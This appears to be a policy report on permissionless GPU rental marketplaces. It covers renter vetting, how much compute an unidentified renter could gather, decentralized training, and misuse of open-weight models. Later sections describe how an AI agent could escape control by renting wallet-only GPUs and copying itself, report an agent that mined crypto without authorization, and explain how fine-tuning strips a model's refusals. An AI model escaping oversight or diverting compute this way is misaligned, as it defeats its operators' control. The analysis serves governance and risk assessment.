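In the table, "not established" means that the answer is unknown, and "not examined" means that the comparison doesn't cover that market's terms. Neither means that a market has no policy. This caveat applies to Aethir and io.net, which are networks with crypto tokens, and to Salad, which rents out home computers. Aethir advertises access for customers in any location, but this marketing doesn't establish what it asks of them. All the dated entries are older than the remote-access rule, so the companies may have changed their terms since.

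| Market and date | What the renter supplies | What the operator verifies | Sanctions or export clause for renters | Party to the contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aethir | Not examined | Not examined | Not examined | Not examined |
| Akash through Console, 2026 | Email, Google or GitHub login; a payment method for more powerful GPUs | Email or login; payment | Not established | Not established |
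| Akash through the renter's own wallet, 2026 | Wallet address | Nothing about identity | None in the protocol | The host, known by its wallet |
| io.net | Not examined | Not examined | Not examined | Not examined |
| MicroDC, March 2026 | Email, phone number, government identity document, liveness check | All of these | Excludes countries under OFAC sanctions or EU or UN embargoes | MicroDC |
| RunPod, as recorded by ConductAtlas on 9 July 2026 | Not established | Not established | Sanctions and export-control lists, embargoed territories, ownership and control | RunPod, Inc. |
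| Salad | Not examined | Not examined | Not examined | Not examined |
| San Francisco Compute, 18 November 2025 | Account application; prepayment or card | An onboarding process with unspecified checks | OFAC's list, Entity List, Denied Persons List, named countries, ownership and control | San Francisco Compute Trading Company LLC |
| Vast.ai, undated | Email; card or crypto payment | Email | Not established | Vast.ai Inc. |

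Some smaller networks let renters choose how to sign up. Spheron's *Website Terms of Use*, for example, allow an account based on an email address, a wallet or a login from an outside code repository. The information such a network has about a renter depends on which option the renter picks.

### What ordinary clouds ask

Ordinary clouds don't ask for much at sign-up either. Akamai's *Get started*, a guide to the cloud service formerly called Linode, tells new customers to confirm an email address and then enter a phone number, "to verify identity and prevent fraud". Akamai also requires a valid payment method for its free trial, to confirm who the customer is. Vultr, another cloud company, verifies an email address and asks for a payment method, which can be a card linked with no deposit. None of these checks requires a passport, and they mainly protect the company from fraud and unpaid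 bills.

For someone who wants one GPU and pays by card, Akash Console therefore requires almost the same things as Akamai, apart from the phone number. Akash's sign-up requirements have become more like those of cloud companies over time. Akash Network's *Console*, a proposal to improve sign-up, reports that a survey of more than a dozen cloud and AI services found they commonly restricted free trials more than Akash did. At the time, anyone could use $10 of credit on Akash without signing up or giving a card. The trial credit is now $1, and users have to sign up.

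Clouds may also check customers in ways they don't announce. A large American company has a lot to lose from a sanctions violation and may well compare its customers' names with OFAC's list, but a sign-up page would not show this. Such a company's contracts at least require it to know where a customer is. The AWS customer agreement (2022) assigned customers in Australia and New Zealand to a local AWS company in each country, which AWS could do only by relying on an address or similar information. Smaller clouds may depend on customers' own statements, as Exoscale and GMI Cloud do, and so may check customers no more strictly than SF Compute or RunPod.

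The difference grows with the size of the order. The largest clouds limit how many GPUs a new account can run, and a customer who wants more has to ask. The cloud then has a chance to find out who the customer is and what the GPUs are for, though it is unclear how often staff look into ownership. Egan and Heim noted that very large orders usually involve negotiation anyway. SF Compute's onboarding and Vast.ai's cluster requests could serve the same purpose. On Akash, a renter with a wallet needs no one's permission to place a larger order and is limited only by money and the GPUs that hosts have available.

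For a small rental paid by card, a permissionless market checks identity only a little less than an ordinary cloud does. The difference is larger when the renter pays from a cryptocurrency wallet, because a bank may never have identified the renter. It is largest when the order is big enough that a cloud would have involved its staff.

### Checks on hosts

Homenode shows that a marketplace has commercial reasons to check hosts more closely than renters. A home user who offers one RTX 4090 has to give a name, while the renter may be identified only by a wallet. Akash reserves the right to run technical tests on the host's machine and to stop payments if the machine is often offline or the host misrepresents its hardware. It may also stop paying a host that misrepresents the machine by using a VPN, a service that routes traffic through another location. One of the outside services listed in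 Akash's privacy policy records each device's hardware and uptime.

Tax law also gives payers a reason to identify the people they pay. The Decentralized Cloud Foundation, a separate body in the Cayman Islands, owns the akash.network website. Akash Network's *Privacy Policy*, in effect since January 2023, requires some people with verified accounts at the foundation to provide the details for a US tax form, including their name, address and tax number. Such forms are for people who receive money, so the foundation would have no similar reason to ask renters for them. It isn't clear whether it asks hosts.

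Vast.ai lets renters limit their search to a "secure cloud". According to Nanos and colleagues, the company says that many of the data centres on its market comply with ISO 27001, an information-security standard. These checks concern the quality and security of the machines and do not show that a host has ever compared a renter's name with a sanctions list.

MicroDC is therefore unusual in asking hosts and renters for the same documents. On OctaSpace, one account can both rent and host, and CUDO Compute defines an account as one through which a user can buy or sell. If such a market verified every host's identity, it would also know who some of its renters are, because they also host, but it would still have to check everyone who only rents.

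## How much computing power an unvetted renter could gather

A renter who gives only a wallet or email address can probably get a handful of data-centre GPUs, and with patience perhaps a few dozen. Training a frontier model today takes tens of thousands. There is no public evidence that an unidentified renter has gathered even hundreds of linked GPUs, but the figures are incomplete, especially for Vast.ai, so it remains possible.

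### Advertised GPUs and available ones

Marketplaces advertise many more GPUs than a customer can rent. GPU.net, for example, was advertising 121,000 GPUs when Nanos, Nishball and Patel tried to rent some, as they report in *GPU.net*. They got booking errors for every SXM H100 and H200, the versions built for fast links to other GPUs. They ended up renting one H100 of the slower PCIe type and, on another continent, a machine with two L40S cards, which are less powerful.

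An advertised GPU total can differ from the number online on a given day, the number of those that are unrented data-centre GPUs, and the largest group that one renter can lease in one place with fast links. This last number matters most for training a large model. Advertised totals can also count the same chip more than once. Of 588 companies that sell GPU time, viabandwidth (2026) could verify only 157 as running their own hardware on their own networks, and many of the rest resell other companies' machines.

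Akash's size is the easiest to check because it publishes its capacity. Messari, a crypto research firm, counted an average of 334 GPUs, 84 of them in use, in what appears to be the first quarter of 2026, according to TokenPost. That was down from about 786 GPUs the quarter before. Around June, Akash's dashboard showed 249 GPUs, with 119 in use, according to Indiebuidl's *Akash Network AKT*. The 130 free GPUs could have been anything from H200s to T4s, which are small chips from 2018. Akash claims it had more than 1,000 GPUs deployed in 2025, but this may include every GPU that was on the network at some point in the year.

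Even if all 249 GPUs were H100s, they would be only a third of the BIS limit of about 758. At Akash's advertised price, 758 H100s would cost about $24,000 a day, nearly twice the $13,000 or so that Akash earned on its best day in early 2025.

Akash's better chips are also often in use. Overclock Labs reported that renters used 59 percent of the H100s and 57 percent of the H200s on average between December 2024 and November 2025, with peaks above 95 percent. Part of this supply depends on the network's community fund, which pays for some of the supply contracts. When Nanos and colleagues tested Akash in 2025, they could not get an H100 or H200. They then asked for a single RTX 4090 and gave up after a few hours without a bid.

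There is no reliable count of the GPUs on Vast.ai, but it could have thousands of H100s, since some of its hosts are large data centres. Peterson, who writes for a competitor, claims in *Vast.ai Alternatives (November 2026)* that only four GPUs are "reliably available" there, apparently meaning four models. An anonymous customer can easily rent single machines, which typically hold up to eight GPUs. Vast.ai supplies clusters on request but otherwise rents out containers, which Nanos and colleagues found could not run the standard software for spreading one job across many machines.

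The figures for io.net come from weak sources. Own Your Mind, a small review site, gives 327,000 registered GPUs but only about 6,720 verified as active each day. CoinClear, another review site, reports that investigations in mid-2024 found many of the listed GPUs were fake, duplicated or broken. If the daily figure is right, about 2 percent of the registered GPUs are active on a given day, and some of those may be gaming cards.

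Aethir's 440,000 "GPU containers" are not necessarily 440,000 GPUs, since one chip can serve several containers. Aethir claims only "thousands" of H100-class chips, which fits its revenue better. Aethir (2026) reports revenue of about $127.8 million for 2025. *Vast.ai GPU rental pricing* (GPU Cost, 2026) lists a median price of $1.93 an hour for an H100 SXM on Vast.ai in June. At that price, Aethir's revenue would pay for about 7,600 H100s rented continuously for a year. Aethir could own more GPUs if many sat idle, but hundreds of thousands of busy data-centre GPUs would have earned far more revenue.

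A network called Gonka may be larger. Its tracker lists a self-reported total of more than 12,000 H100-equivalents, according to Coinlive. But Gonka uses them for inference, running finished models to answer users' requests. Separate machines can answer separate requests, so the total doesn't show that anyone could rent the chips as a group to train a model.

The largest groups of H100-class chips that testers found on demand had eight GPUs. Nanos and colleagues report that the marketplace Hydra Host listed eight H100s in Vietnam and eight H200s in each of three other places, but had no A100s or B200s available. The tests took place around autumn 2025, when GPUs were fairly cheap. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that the price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, by which time on-demand capacity had sold out. Finding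 a large group of GPUs without a contract has probably become harder since the tests.

### How much training the chips could do

The size of a training run is the number of chips, times the peak speed of each, times the share of that peak they sustain, times the number of seconds. For 758 H100s that sustain 40 percent of their 16-bit peak for 90 days, this gives:

758 × (9.9 × 10^14) × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP

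That is roughly a ninth of the usual estimate for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. It is less than a two-hundredth of the estimate for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025.

The legal thresholds for frontier models are higher too. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 FLOP. California's law on frontier AI applies to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Both laws put duties on the model's developer, so neither requires a GPU host to check its renters.

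The table applies the same formula to other quantities, using GPU Cost's June prices for H100s. For B300s, it uses the $4.23 price of the older B200 and assumes a B300 performs 2.25 × 10^15 16-bit operations per second, about 2.3 times as many as an H100.

| GPUs rented for 90 days | Training computation | Cost | What the quantity represents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 H100s | 2.5 × 10^22 FLOP | $33,000 | The H100s free on demand at Hydra Host |
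| 249 H100s | 7.7 × 10^23 FLOP | $1.0 million | All of Akash in June, if every GPU were an H100 |
| 758 H100s | 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP | $3.2 million | The BIS limit |
| 3,250 H100s | 10^25 FLOP | $13.5 million | The EU threshold |
| 2,304 B300s | 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP | $21 million | A cluster supplied by Aethir |
| 32,500 H100s | 10^26 FLOP | $135 million | The California threshold |

These cost estimates are probably too low for orders of thousands of GPUs, which would use up the cheap offers and push up the price. But even at twice the price, a well-funded start-up could afford 758 H100s for 90 days. The main obstacle for an anonymous renter is finding that many GPUs in one place.

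### The cluster of 2,304 B300s

The largest single block found on a marketplace network is a cluster of 2,304 B300 GPUs. Aethir is supplying it to a business customer through Axe Compute, a company that sells Aethir's capacity. Aethir planned to bring the cluster online in one American data centre by the third quarter of 2026.

In 90 days, the cluster could exceed the EU threshold and do about three-quarters of GPT-4's estimated training computation. Reaching 10^26 FLOP would take about 18 months. A network that pools other people's GPUs can therefore supply enough computing power to matter for frontier AI governance.

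However, nobody can rent this cluster with a new wallet and a small deposit. The contract lasts several years, and the customer has to pay whether or not it uses the chips. Aethir values the contract at $260 million, which would be about $4.29 per GPU-hour if it lasts three years, close to the June price of a B200 on Vast.ai. A seller is unlikely to commit this much hardware without at least knowing the name of the company that signed.

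The cluster is also more than ten times the BIS limit, which doesn't apply here because the chips are in the United States. Aethir advertises larger clusters, of up to 4,000 GPUs, on its enterprise website.

### Why scattered GPUs do less work

A renter who cannot find one large block of GPUs could rent from many hosts instead, like the Shanghai laboratory that rented 900 H100s from 30 hosts. The chips would have the same combined peak speed as a single block of the same size, but they would get less training done because they would have to keep exchanging results between hosts.

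In the usual training method, several groups of chips each hold a copy of the model. Each group processes its own batch of text and calculates how to adjust the model's numbers. The groups then average their adjustments, update their copies and start the next batch. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* explains that this can happen several times a second in a data centre.

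Data centres have special links for this traffic. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) gives speeds of hundreds of gigabytes per second inside a server and tens of gigabytes per second between servers. Internet connections carry hundreds of megabits per second, and a gigabyte is 8,000 megabits. Akash's software did not support the fast links between servers until recently. An Akash governance proposal, reproduced on the website Polkachu, lists support for them among the engineering work of the second quarter of 2026. A host that owns a linked cluster can now offer it on Akash, but the software cannot create such links between machines that belong to different hosts in different cities.

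Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates how long it would take to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, using the ordinary method over home connections. The model has 671 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. At an upload speed of 60 megabits per second, one exchange of adjustments would take about eight days. Training requires about 235,000 exchanges, so the whole run would take about 5,000 years.

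A method called DiLoCo can cut this traffic 500-fold by letting each site train alone for up to 500 steps before exchanging results. The loss of quality is small but grows with the number of sites. Epoch AI cites tests in which going from one site to eight was equivalent to losing a third of the computing power. It estimates from this that 10,000 sites would need about six times as much computation as one site to train an equally good model. By the same rough rule, 30 sites would need almost twice as much, so the laboratory's 900 scattered H100s would be equivalent to about 460 in one place.

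Sites can also send less each time. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) had each site send only the 64 largest of every 4,096 adjustments, rounded to two bits each. Each site stored what it left out and added it to later updates. This cut traffic more than 146-fold.

A large model also doesn't fit in a gaming card's memory, so Avraham and colleagues divided theirs into seven stages, with each machine holding only one. Without compression, a machine would have to send 671 megabits to the next stage for each piece of text, which would take several seconds on a 200-megabit connection. They redesigned the model so that machines could send about a hundredth as much.

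Unreliable machines also waste computing power. Avraham and colleagues report that Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours, when it trained its Llama 3 405B model on 16,384 H100s. Meta could replace a failed chip and restart from a saved copy. On a marketplace, a host can unplug a machine without warning, and the renter may not find another at the same price. Peterson found that prices on Vast.ai move by about 7 percent a day in a typical week.

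Distance alone doesn't make training inefficient. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes how one developer could train a model across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes large cloud companies that link their own data centres from communities that train models over the internet. A large company can pay for dedicated fibre-optic cables between its sites, but someone renting from 30 strangers has to use the hosts' existing connections.

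### The largest training runs over the internet

Several groups have trained models in this way. The table's figures for Consilience and Covenant-72B are based on a common rule of thumb that training takes six FLOP per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training text.

| Model | Chips at one time | Training computation | Efficiency | Who could contribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
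| INTELLECT-1, 10 billion parameters | Up to 112 H100s at 14 sites | 6 × 10^22 FLOP | 82% of the time spent computing | Approved participants |
| Consilience, 40 billion parameters | Not established | About 2.9 × 10^23 FLOP | Not established | Approved participants |
| Covenant-72B, 72 billion parameters | Usually 8 B200s at each of up to 20 sites | About 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP | 94.5% of the time spent computing | Anyone with suitable hardware |
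| Pluralis-8B, 8.6 billion parameters | 44 machines run by the developer and about 60 from contributors | 3.1 × 10^22 FLOP | 24% of the chips' peak speed | Anyone with an accepted GPU, while places lasted |

The efficiency figures measure different things. Covenant's sites trained for 20 minutes at a time and then took about 70 seconds to exchange results, so they spent 94.5 percent of the time training. That figure doesn't show how close to their peak the chips ran while training. The 24 percent for Pluralis-8B does, and it is well below the 40 percent assumed for a data centre. Avraham and colleagues also found that Pluralis-8B processed 63 percent as much text per unit of available computing power as a similar model trained on a cluster of H100s.

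Covenant-72B is the largest of the four by computation. It scored 67.1 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023 and trained on nearly twice as much text, scored 65.6 percent. But gathering the chips doesn't guarantee a useful model. Consilience used more than half as much computation as Covenant-72B and scored 24.2 percent, no better than guessing among four answers.

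One medium-sized rental could do the same computation as any of these runs. At 40 percent of peak speed, about 154 H100s in one data centre could do the computation for Covenant-72B in 90 days for about $640,000. For Pluralis-8B, 23 H100s could do it in the 40 days that the run lasted, for about $42,000. Both GPU counts are far below the BIS limit.

### Open marketplaces or recruited partners

None of the four runs is a clear case of someone renting many GPUs from strangers on a marketplace. The organisers of INTELLECT-1 and Consilience chose who could take part. Covenant-72B was open to anyone, and at least 70 participants contributed over the course of the run. They earned rewards through Bittensor, a crypto network, so the developers attracted people who already had access to B200s. Some of those people may have rented their chips, but it isn't clear where the chips came from.

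Pluralis Research, the company that ran Pluralis-8B, also let strangers join, but it checked their machines. Each machine needed at least 24 gigabytes of GPU memory, a fast enough connection and an unmodified copy of the company's software. Contributors had to log in, so Pluralis could exclude anyone who misbehaved. The company kept the first and last stages of the model on its own machines. It also limited the run to about 60 contributors at a time, although it received requests to join from 612 internet addresses.

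Many of the contributors' machines were probably not home computers. Half had more than about 500 gigabytes of ordinary memory, many times what a gaming computer has, and 22 percent of the GPUs were L40S data-centre cards. Some contributors may therefore have rented servers, possibly on a marketplace, to take part.

A renter with a secret project couldn't advertise for volunteers and would have to pay for every machine. But Avraham and colleagues have published Agora's code, so the renter would not need to solve the networking problems from scratch. The renter could install the software on machines from many hosts, none of whom would need to know about the others.

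### Whether internet training could reach the frontier

Epoch AI expects that training runs conducted over the internet won't match the scale of frontier training this decade. In December 2025, it found that the largest internet runs had used about a thousandth as much computation as Grok 4's training. These runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with five-fold for frontier models. If both rates continued, internet training would catch up in about five and a half years.

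Epoch AI doubts that the developers can find enough chips to keep this up. To estimate how large their networks could become, it looked at the size of past networks. Folding@home, a project in which volunteers lent their computers to simulate proteins, peaked at 2.43 × 10^18 FLOP per second. At that speed, a network could perform about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, roughly the amount used to train GPT-4. The equipment behind Bitcoin is worth about $30 billion, and the same amount spent on an AI data centre would allow a training run of about 3 × 10^27 FLOP. From these comparisons, Epoch AI concludes that internet training networks could grow to between 30 and 3,000 times their present size.

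Folding@home and Bitcoin support very different forecasts, and neither closely resembles the situation of an anonymous renter. Folding@home's volunteers donated their computing power to science, while Bitcoin miners buy specialized machines because the network pays them. A training network that paid as reliably as Bitcoin might attract far more GPUs than today's projects have, but its owners would compete with AI companies for the same chips.

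The runs completed in 2026 don't yet show another 20-fold jump. In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest runs had used between 6 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^23 FLOP. Covenant-72B falls within that range, and Pluralis-8B is below it. This is only weak evidence of a slowdown, since Pluralis deliberately restricted its run to smaller GPUs and admitted only a few dozen contributors at a time.

Developers of these systems are more optimistic. Pluralis Research's *Decentralized Training Looms* argues that slow connections are not a fundamental barrier. Epoch AI largely agrees, and thinks that training at frontier scale over the internet is technically feasible. They disagree mostly about whether anyone will contribute enough chips. Pluralis has a commercial interest in the answer, but its 8-billion-parameter run shows that gaming cards on ordinary connections can train a model together.

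A stronger reason to expect more from scattered GPUs is that AI training has changed. Developers now do much of it by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and learns from the attempts that succeed. Separate machines can generate the attempts with a slightly outdated copy of the model, so they don't need to exchange results several times a second and can work over slower links. Prime Intellect, the company behind INTELLECT-1, used this approach for INTELLECT-2, which improved an existing model with 32 billion parameters. More than 800 machines took part, and those generating attempts used four times as much computing power as those updating the model. A renter who already has a capable model could improve it in the same way on scattered marketplace GPUs.

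## Harms that need little computing power

Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of GPUs, but running a finished model takes far fewer. Nobody seems able to gather thousands of GPUs on a marketplace, but that is less reassuring if someone can do serious harm with eight. An unidentified renter might run a strong open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download. The renter might also fine-tune the model, training it a little further so that it no longer refuses harmful requests. The renter might even be an AI agent, a program in which a model carries out tasks by itself.

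People can do most of this without a marketplace. They can buy hardware, open an ordinary cloud account or pay a hosted service that runs the model for them. A marketplace adds to the danger only if it is cheaper than these, watches its customers less closely or admits customers the others would refuse.

### One server can run a very large model

A computer needs enough memory to hold all of a model's parameters if it is to run the model at a useful speed. The amount is the number of parameters times the bits that store each one, divided by eight to convert bits to bytes. For a trillion parameters at 4 bits each:

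10^12 × 4 ÷ 8 = 5 × 10^11 bytes, or 500 gigabytes

A server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of memory, 80 on each chip. A trillion parameters stored at 4 bits each take up 500 gigabytes, which leaves 140 for the software and the text the model is working on. Developers often store parameters at 8 or 16 bits, and reducing them to 4 usually makes the model somewhat worse. A renter who wanted to keep a trillion parameters at 8 bits could use eight H200s, which have more memory.

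| Model | Memory for the parameters | A machine that can hold them | Share of the BIS limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 billion parameters at 4 bits | 13.5 GB | One RTX 5090 gaming card (32 GB) | 0.06% |
| 122 billion parameters at 8 bits | 122 GB | Two H100s (160 GB) | 0.3% |
| 1 trillion parameters at 4 bits | 500 GB | Eight H100s (640 GB) | 1.1% |
| 1 trillion parameters at 8 bits | 1,000 GB | Eight H200s (1,128 GB) | 1.1% |

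The second row is consistent with what Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) found in practice in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. They ran a 122-billion-parameter model, with files of about 119 gigabytes, on two H100s. They put the rent at $5 to $8 an hour from cloud providers.

The most H100-class chips that testers found together on demand was also eight. At Vast.ai's median price in June, eight H100s cost about $15 an hour, or $370 a day. In a year they would perform about 10^23 FLOP, a thousandth of California's threshold for frontier models.

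### How far open models trail the frontier

The danger of such a rental depends on how good the downloadable models are. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, estimated in July 2026 that the leading open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones at cyberattacks. Through most of 2025 the gap had been 6 to 10 months. The July estimate comes from *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which covers two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro.

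AISI used two kinds of test. The first was 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, for people ranging from technically minded beginners to those with ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well on these as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. The second was simulated attacks on company networks. An attack on the one network AISI describes in detail takes 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than another model seven months older, so the 4-to-7-month range fits it less well than it fits GLM-5.2.

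A model can be only months behind the frontier and still be much less capable. In April 2026, two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the biggest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had seen. AISI warns that its estimate doesn't predict whether open models will repeat those jumps as quickly. Kimi K3, a Chinese model that came out in July with open weights due later that month, performed "significantly below" the newest frontier models in a joint British and American test (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). It did better than GLM-5.2, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

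The simulated networks also had no defenders to notice and respond to the attack, so a high score doesn't show that a model could break into a well-guarded company. But AISI made little effort to get the best performance out of the open models, and thinks it slightly underestimated their abilities.

The lag matters for marketplaces because a renter can do more harm with the same eight GPUs each time a better open model appears, unless the new model is too large to run on them. A threshold in chips or FLOP limits what a renter can train, but it does little to limit what they can do with an open model that someone else has trained at great expense.

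### What the marketplace adds to running a model

A permissionless marketplace adds almost nothing for smaller models. Air and colleagues also used models with 27 billion and 35 billion parameters, which are small enough for a high-end gaming card. Someone who owns such a card can run them at home without dealing with any provider.

A trillion-parameter model needs more expensive hardware. A new server with eight H100s costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, which a hostile government can afford but a small criminal group may not want to spend. Renting by the hour avoids that expense, whether from a marketplace or an ordinary cloud. The large clouds limit how many GPUs a new customer can start, so the marketplace's main advantage is that renters don't have to explain why they want eight.

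Hosted services are usually the cheapest option because many customers share each machine. AISI estimated that one attempt at a simulated network, using up to 100 million tokens, would cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro at the developers' advertised prices. Eight H100s could be rented for about three hours with $46, and for less than five minutes with $1.19. A lone renter also pays for idle time, so renting makes financial sense only for someone who keeps the server busy.

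Secrecy is the better reason to rent. A hosted service receives every request, so it can look for signs of an attack and ban the customer. Someone who runs the model on a rented server, whether on AWS or Akash, doesn't send those requests to a model company. After an attack, AWS would have the customer's details to give the police, while an Akash host would have a wallet address. However, the Akash host is a stranger who may be able to inspect the job.

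For cyberattacks, the marketplace gives renters some extra anonymity and a way around the large clouds' limits on new accounts. How much the anonymity helps attackers is unclear, since some hosted services may not closely check what customers ask for. In AISI's tests, the open models' safeguards were a minor obstacle, and The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 helped with attacks without objecting.

### Removing a model's refusals

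Developers train models to refuse some requests, such as those for help with weapons. A company that runs its own closed model can add other protections, such as a second program that monitors conversations. It can also fix weaknesses after release and close accounts. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer has none of these controls over their copies, and they can undo the refusals with further training.

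AISI wrote in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) that people can remove an open model's safeguards "quickly and cheaply", but gave no price. This takes a tiny amount of computing power compared with training the model, although fine-tuning a model usually needs more memory than running it. The largest open models may therefore be too big to fine-tune on one server, but smaller ones fit.

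Refusals can hinder misuse. The 122-billion-parameter model that Air and colleagues used refused 77 of 124 requests to break into a test machine and copy itself there. People probably have a stronger reason to remove refusals for biology, because developers of closed models have put much of their safeguarding effort there. When AISI compared two closed models released six months apart, its experts needed 10 minutes to defeat the biological safeguards of one and more than 7 hours for the other. Safeguards on open models have improved much less.

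AISI also has evidence that unrestricted help from a model could matter. It asked people without a scientific background to write a laboratory plan for recovering a virus. Those who could use a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible plan, compared with those who had only the internet. But writing a plan is much easier than carrying it out, and the experiment used frontier models rather than models an anonymous renter could download.

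Developers of open models could instead leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that removing a model's safeguards exposes less. In October 2026, AISI reported that this worked in open models of proteins, but that the protection might not survive fine-tuning. Teaching a model the missing material takes suitable data and more skill than training it to stop refusing requests, so a shortage of GPUs may not be the main obstacle.

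Customer checks would do very little to stop people from fine-tuning a model to remove its refusals. Once one person has done it, they can publish the altered model, and everyone else can download it without doing any fine-tuning. To prevent this, every GPU provider in the world would have to turn away everyone willing to try, and something would also have to stop people using a gaming card at home. Like permissionless marketplaces, ordinary clouds that rent out raw computing power normally don't inspect customers' training data. A company that sells fine-tuning as a service receives the data and could refuse the job, but customers can already avoid it by using any ordinary cloud.

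### Tests of an agent that copies itself

An AI agent that wanted to escape its operators' control would need somewhere else to run. It might rent a machine, put a copy of its model there and start again. AISI studies whether models could do this with a set of 20 tests, described in AISI's *RepliBench*, from April 2025. The researchers worked out which abilities an agent would need and tested each one separately:

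- obtaining a copy of the model's parameters;
- obtaining money or computing power;
- installing the copy on new machines;
- keeping access to those machines and staying out of human control.

AISI ran the tests in a closed environment and used imitation versions of cloud providers and payment companies where possible. It gave each model ten attempts at a task and recorded whether at least one succeeded. By this measure, the best of seven models had a better than even chance of success on 15 of the 20 tests, but on only 9 when AISI used the hardest versions.

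The models were good at navigating cloud companies' websites, choosing a machine of the right size and sending crypto. They failed completely at a simple know-your-customer check and struggled to set up copies that would keep running.

Scores have risen quickly. On 11 of the 20 tests, AISI found that the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time, while two models had exceeded 60 percent by summer 2025. The two models were still best at obtaining money and computing power, and weaker at installing copies and keeping them running. These results are more than a year old, so current models are probably better. AISI's blog listed no newer results in late October 2026.

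An agent that scores 60 percent on separate tasks wouldn't necessarily escape 60 percent of the time. If it had a 60 percent chance at each of four steps and only one try at each, it would complete them all about 13 percent of the time. A real agent might get more tries, but it would have to avoid attention throughout. AISI's *Trends Report* said that models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* said that even a perfect score would not show that a model could copy itself across the internet or would try to without being told.

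Air and colleagues have since tested the whole sequence, with agents that broke into machines instead of renting them. Each machine had a deliberate weakness and no defences. An open model with 27 billion parameters installed a working copy of itself in a third of the attempts it did not refuse. In a separate trial, the model spread across rented machines in four countries in under three hours. The researchers had rented these machines themselves, two of them through Spheron, so the trial did not test whether an agent could rent GPUs.

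In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) doubts that a large model could spread secretly. Copying its files is easy, but the copies need so much storage and computing power that somebody would notice. Hintze doesn't test this claim, and it seems more convincing for an office server than for a GPU marketplace, where hosts expect customers to download large models and run them all day. Air and colleagues make a similar point about GPU servers in general.

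### Agents and computing power in 2026

There is no established case of an agent renting GPUs on its own initiative, but a reported case from May 2026 comes close. *AI Agent Blows $6,531 AWS Bill Scanning DN42 Hobby Network* (Cross, 2026) describes an operator who asked an agent to scan a network run by hobbyists. The agent started five large AWS servers, and the bill reached $6,531 in a day, though a server costing $5 to $10 a month could have handled the job. The servers had ordinary processors, not GPUs. The agent was also doing its operator's work on its operator's account, so checking the customer's identity would not have prevented the bill.

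Tom's Hardware's *Crafty AI tool caught repurposing its training GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining* describes another agent, the experimental ROME, which began mining cryptocurrency without being told to while researchers connected with Alibaba were training it. It used the GPUs already provided for its training and didn't rent any. Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged the mining. The researchers attributed it to reinforcement learning, which had led the agent to try actions they hadn't intended.

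No one has shown that either agent was trying to escape. But ROME's mining suggests how an agent could earn its own money, and a marketplace that requires only a wallet would accept that money.

### What the marketplace adds for an agent

A marketplace that requires only a crypto wallet lets an AI agent skip the identity check, which every model in AISI's 2025 tests failed. Agents in those tests could already handle crypto payments. A human criminal can use a real passport or borrow an accomplice's, but an agent acting alone has no legal identity. Ordinary cloud providers that don't ask for a passport usually require a payment card, which an agent could not get from a bank by itself. To address this problem, Egan and Heim suggested requiring every customer to be a legal entity.

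Air and colleagues think the main obstacle for an agent that breaks into machines is probably finding vulnerable servers with GPUs. The marketplace also removes this obstacle, because it lists servers with GPUs and their prices, and an agent with money could rent one instead of breaking in.

This advantage may not last. AISI expected models to get much better at passing identity checks as their image tools improved, and an agent that can pass them could rent from an ordinary cloud. An agent could also persuade or pay a person to open an account. An agent that already controls its operator's cloud account does not need a marketplace until the operator notices and shuts it out.

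Renting also costs money for as long as the copy runs. Air and colleagues estimate that the single GPU their smaller models needed rents for $1 to $2 an hour, so a hundred copies would cost $2,400 to $4,800 a day. A copy on Akash would stop when its deposit ran out. An agent that had to pay its own rent would need a steady income, and AISI's tests don't show that models can earn one.

While the money lasted, the copies would be harder to shut down than on an ordinary cloud. AWS can close an account and stop every machine in it, but on Akash each host would have to end its own lease, and the agent could have used a different wallet for every copy.

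## Whether sanctioned and restricted buyers use these markets

Restricted Chinese companies rent American chips in large numbers, but in nearly every reported case they signed an ordinary contract with a data centre or cloud company. The main published evidence that any of them used crypto tools to hide their identities is an August 2024 Wall Street Journal investigation, which describes deals arranged by brokers. Small anonymous rentals could still be common but go unreported, because a host who sees only a wallet address doesn't know who the renter is.

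### How much China rents abroad

The figure of 670,000 H100-equivalents that IAPS cites comes from King (2026), *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* King first works out the most that China could be renting. Chip makers sold about 20 million H100-equivalents between 2022 and 2025. About 16 million of these went to companies outside China that rent out computing. American AI developers use about 5 million of those. After examining the smaller buyers, King concludes that about 9 million are available for anyone to rent.

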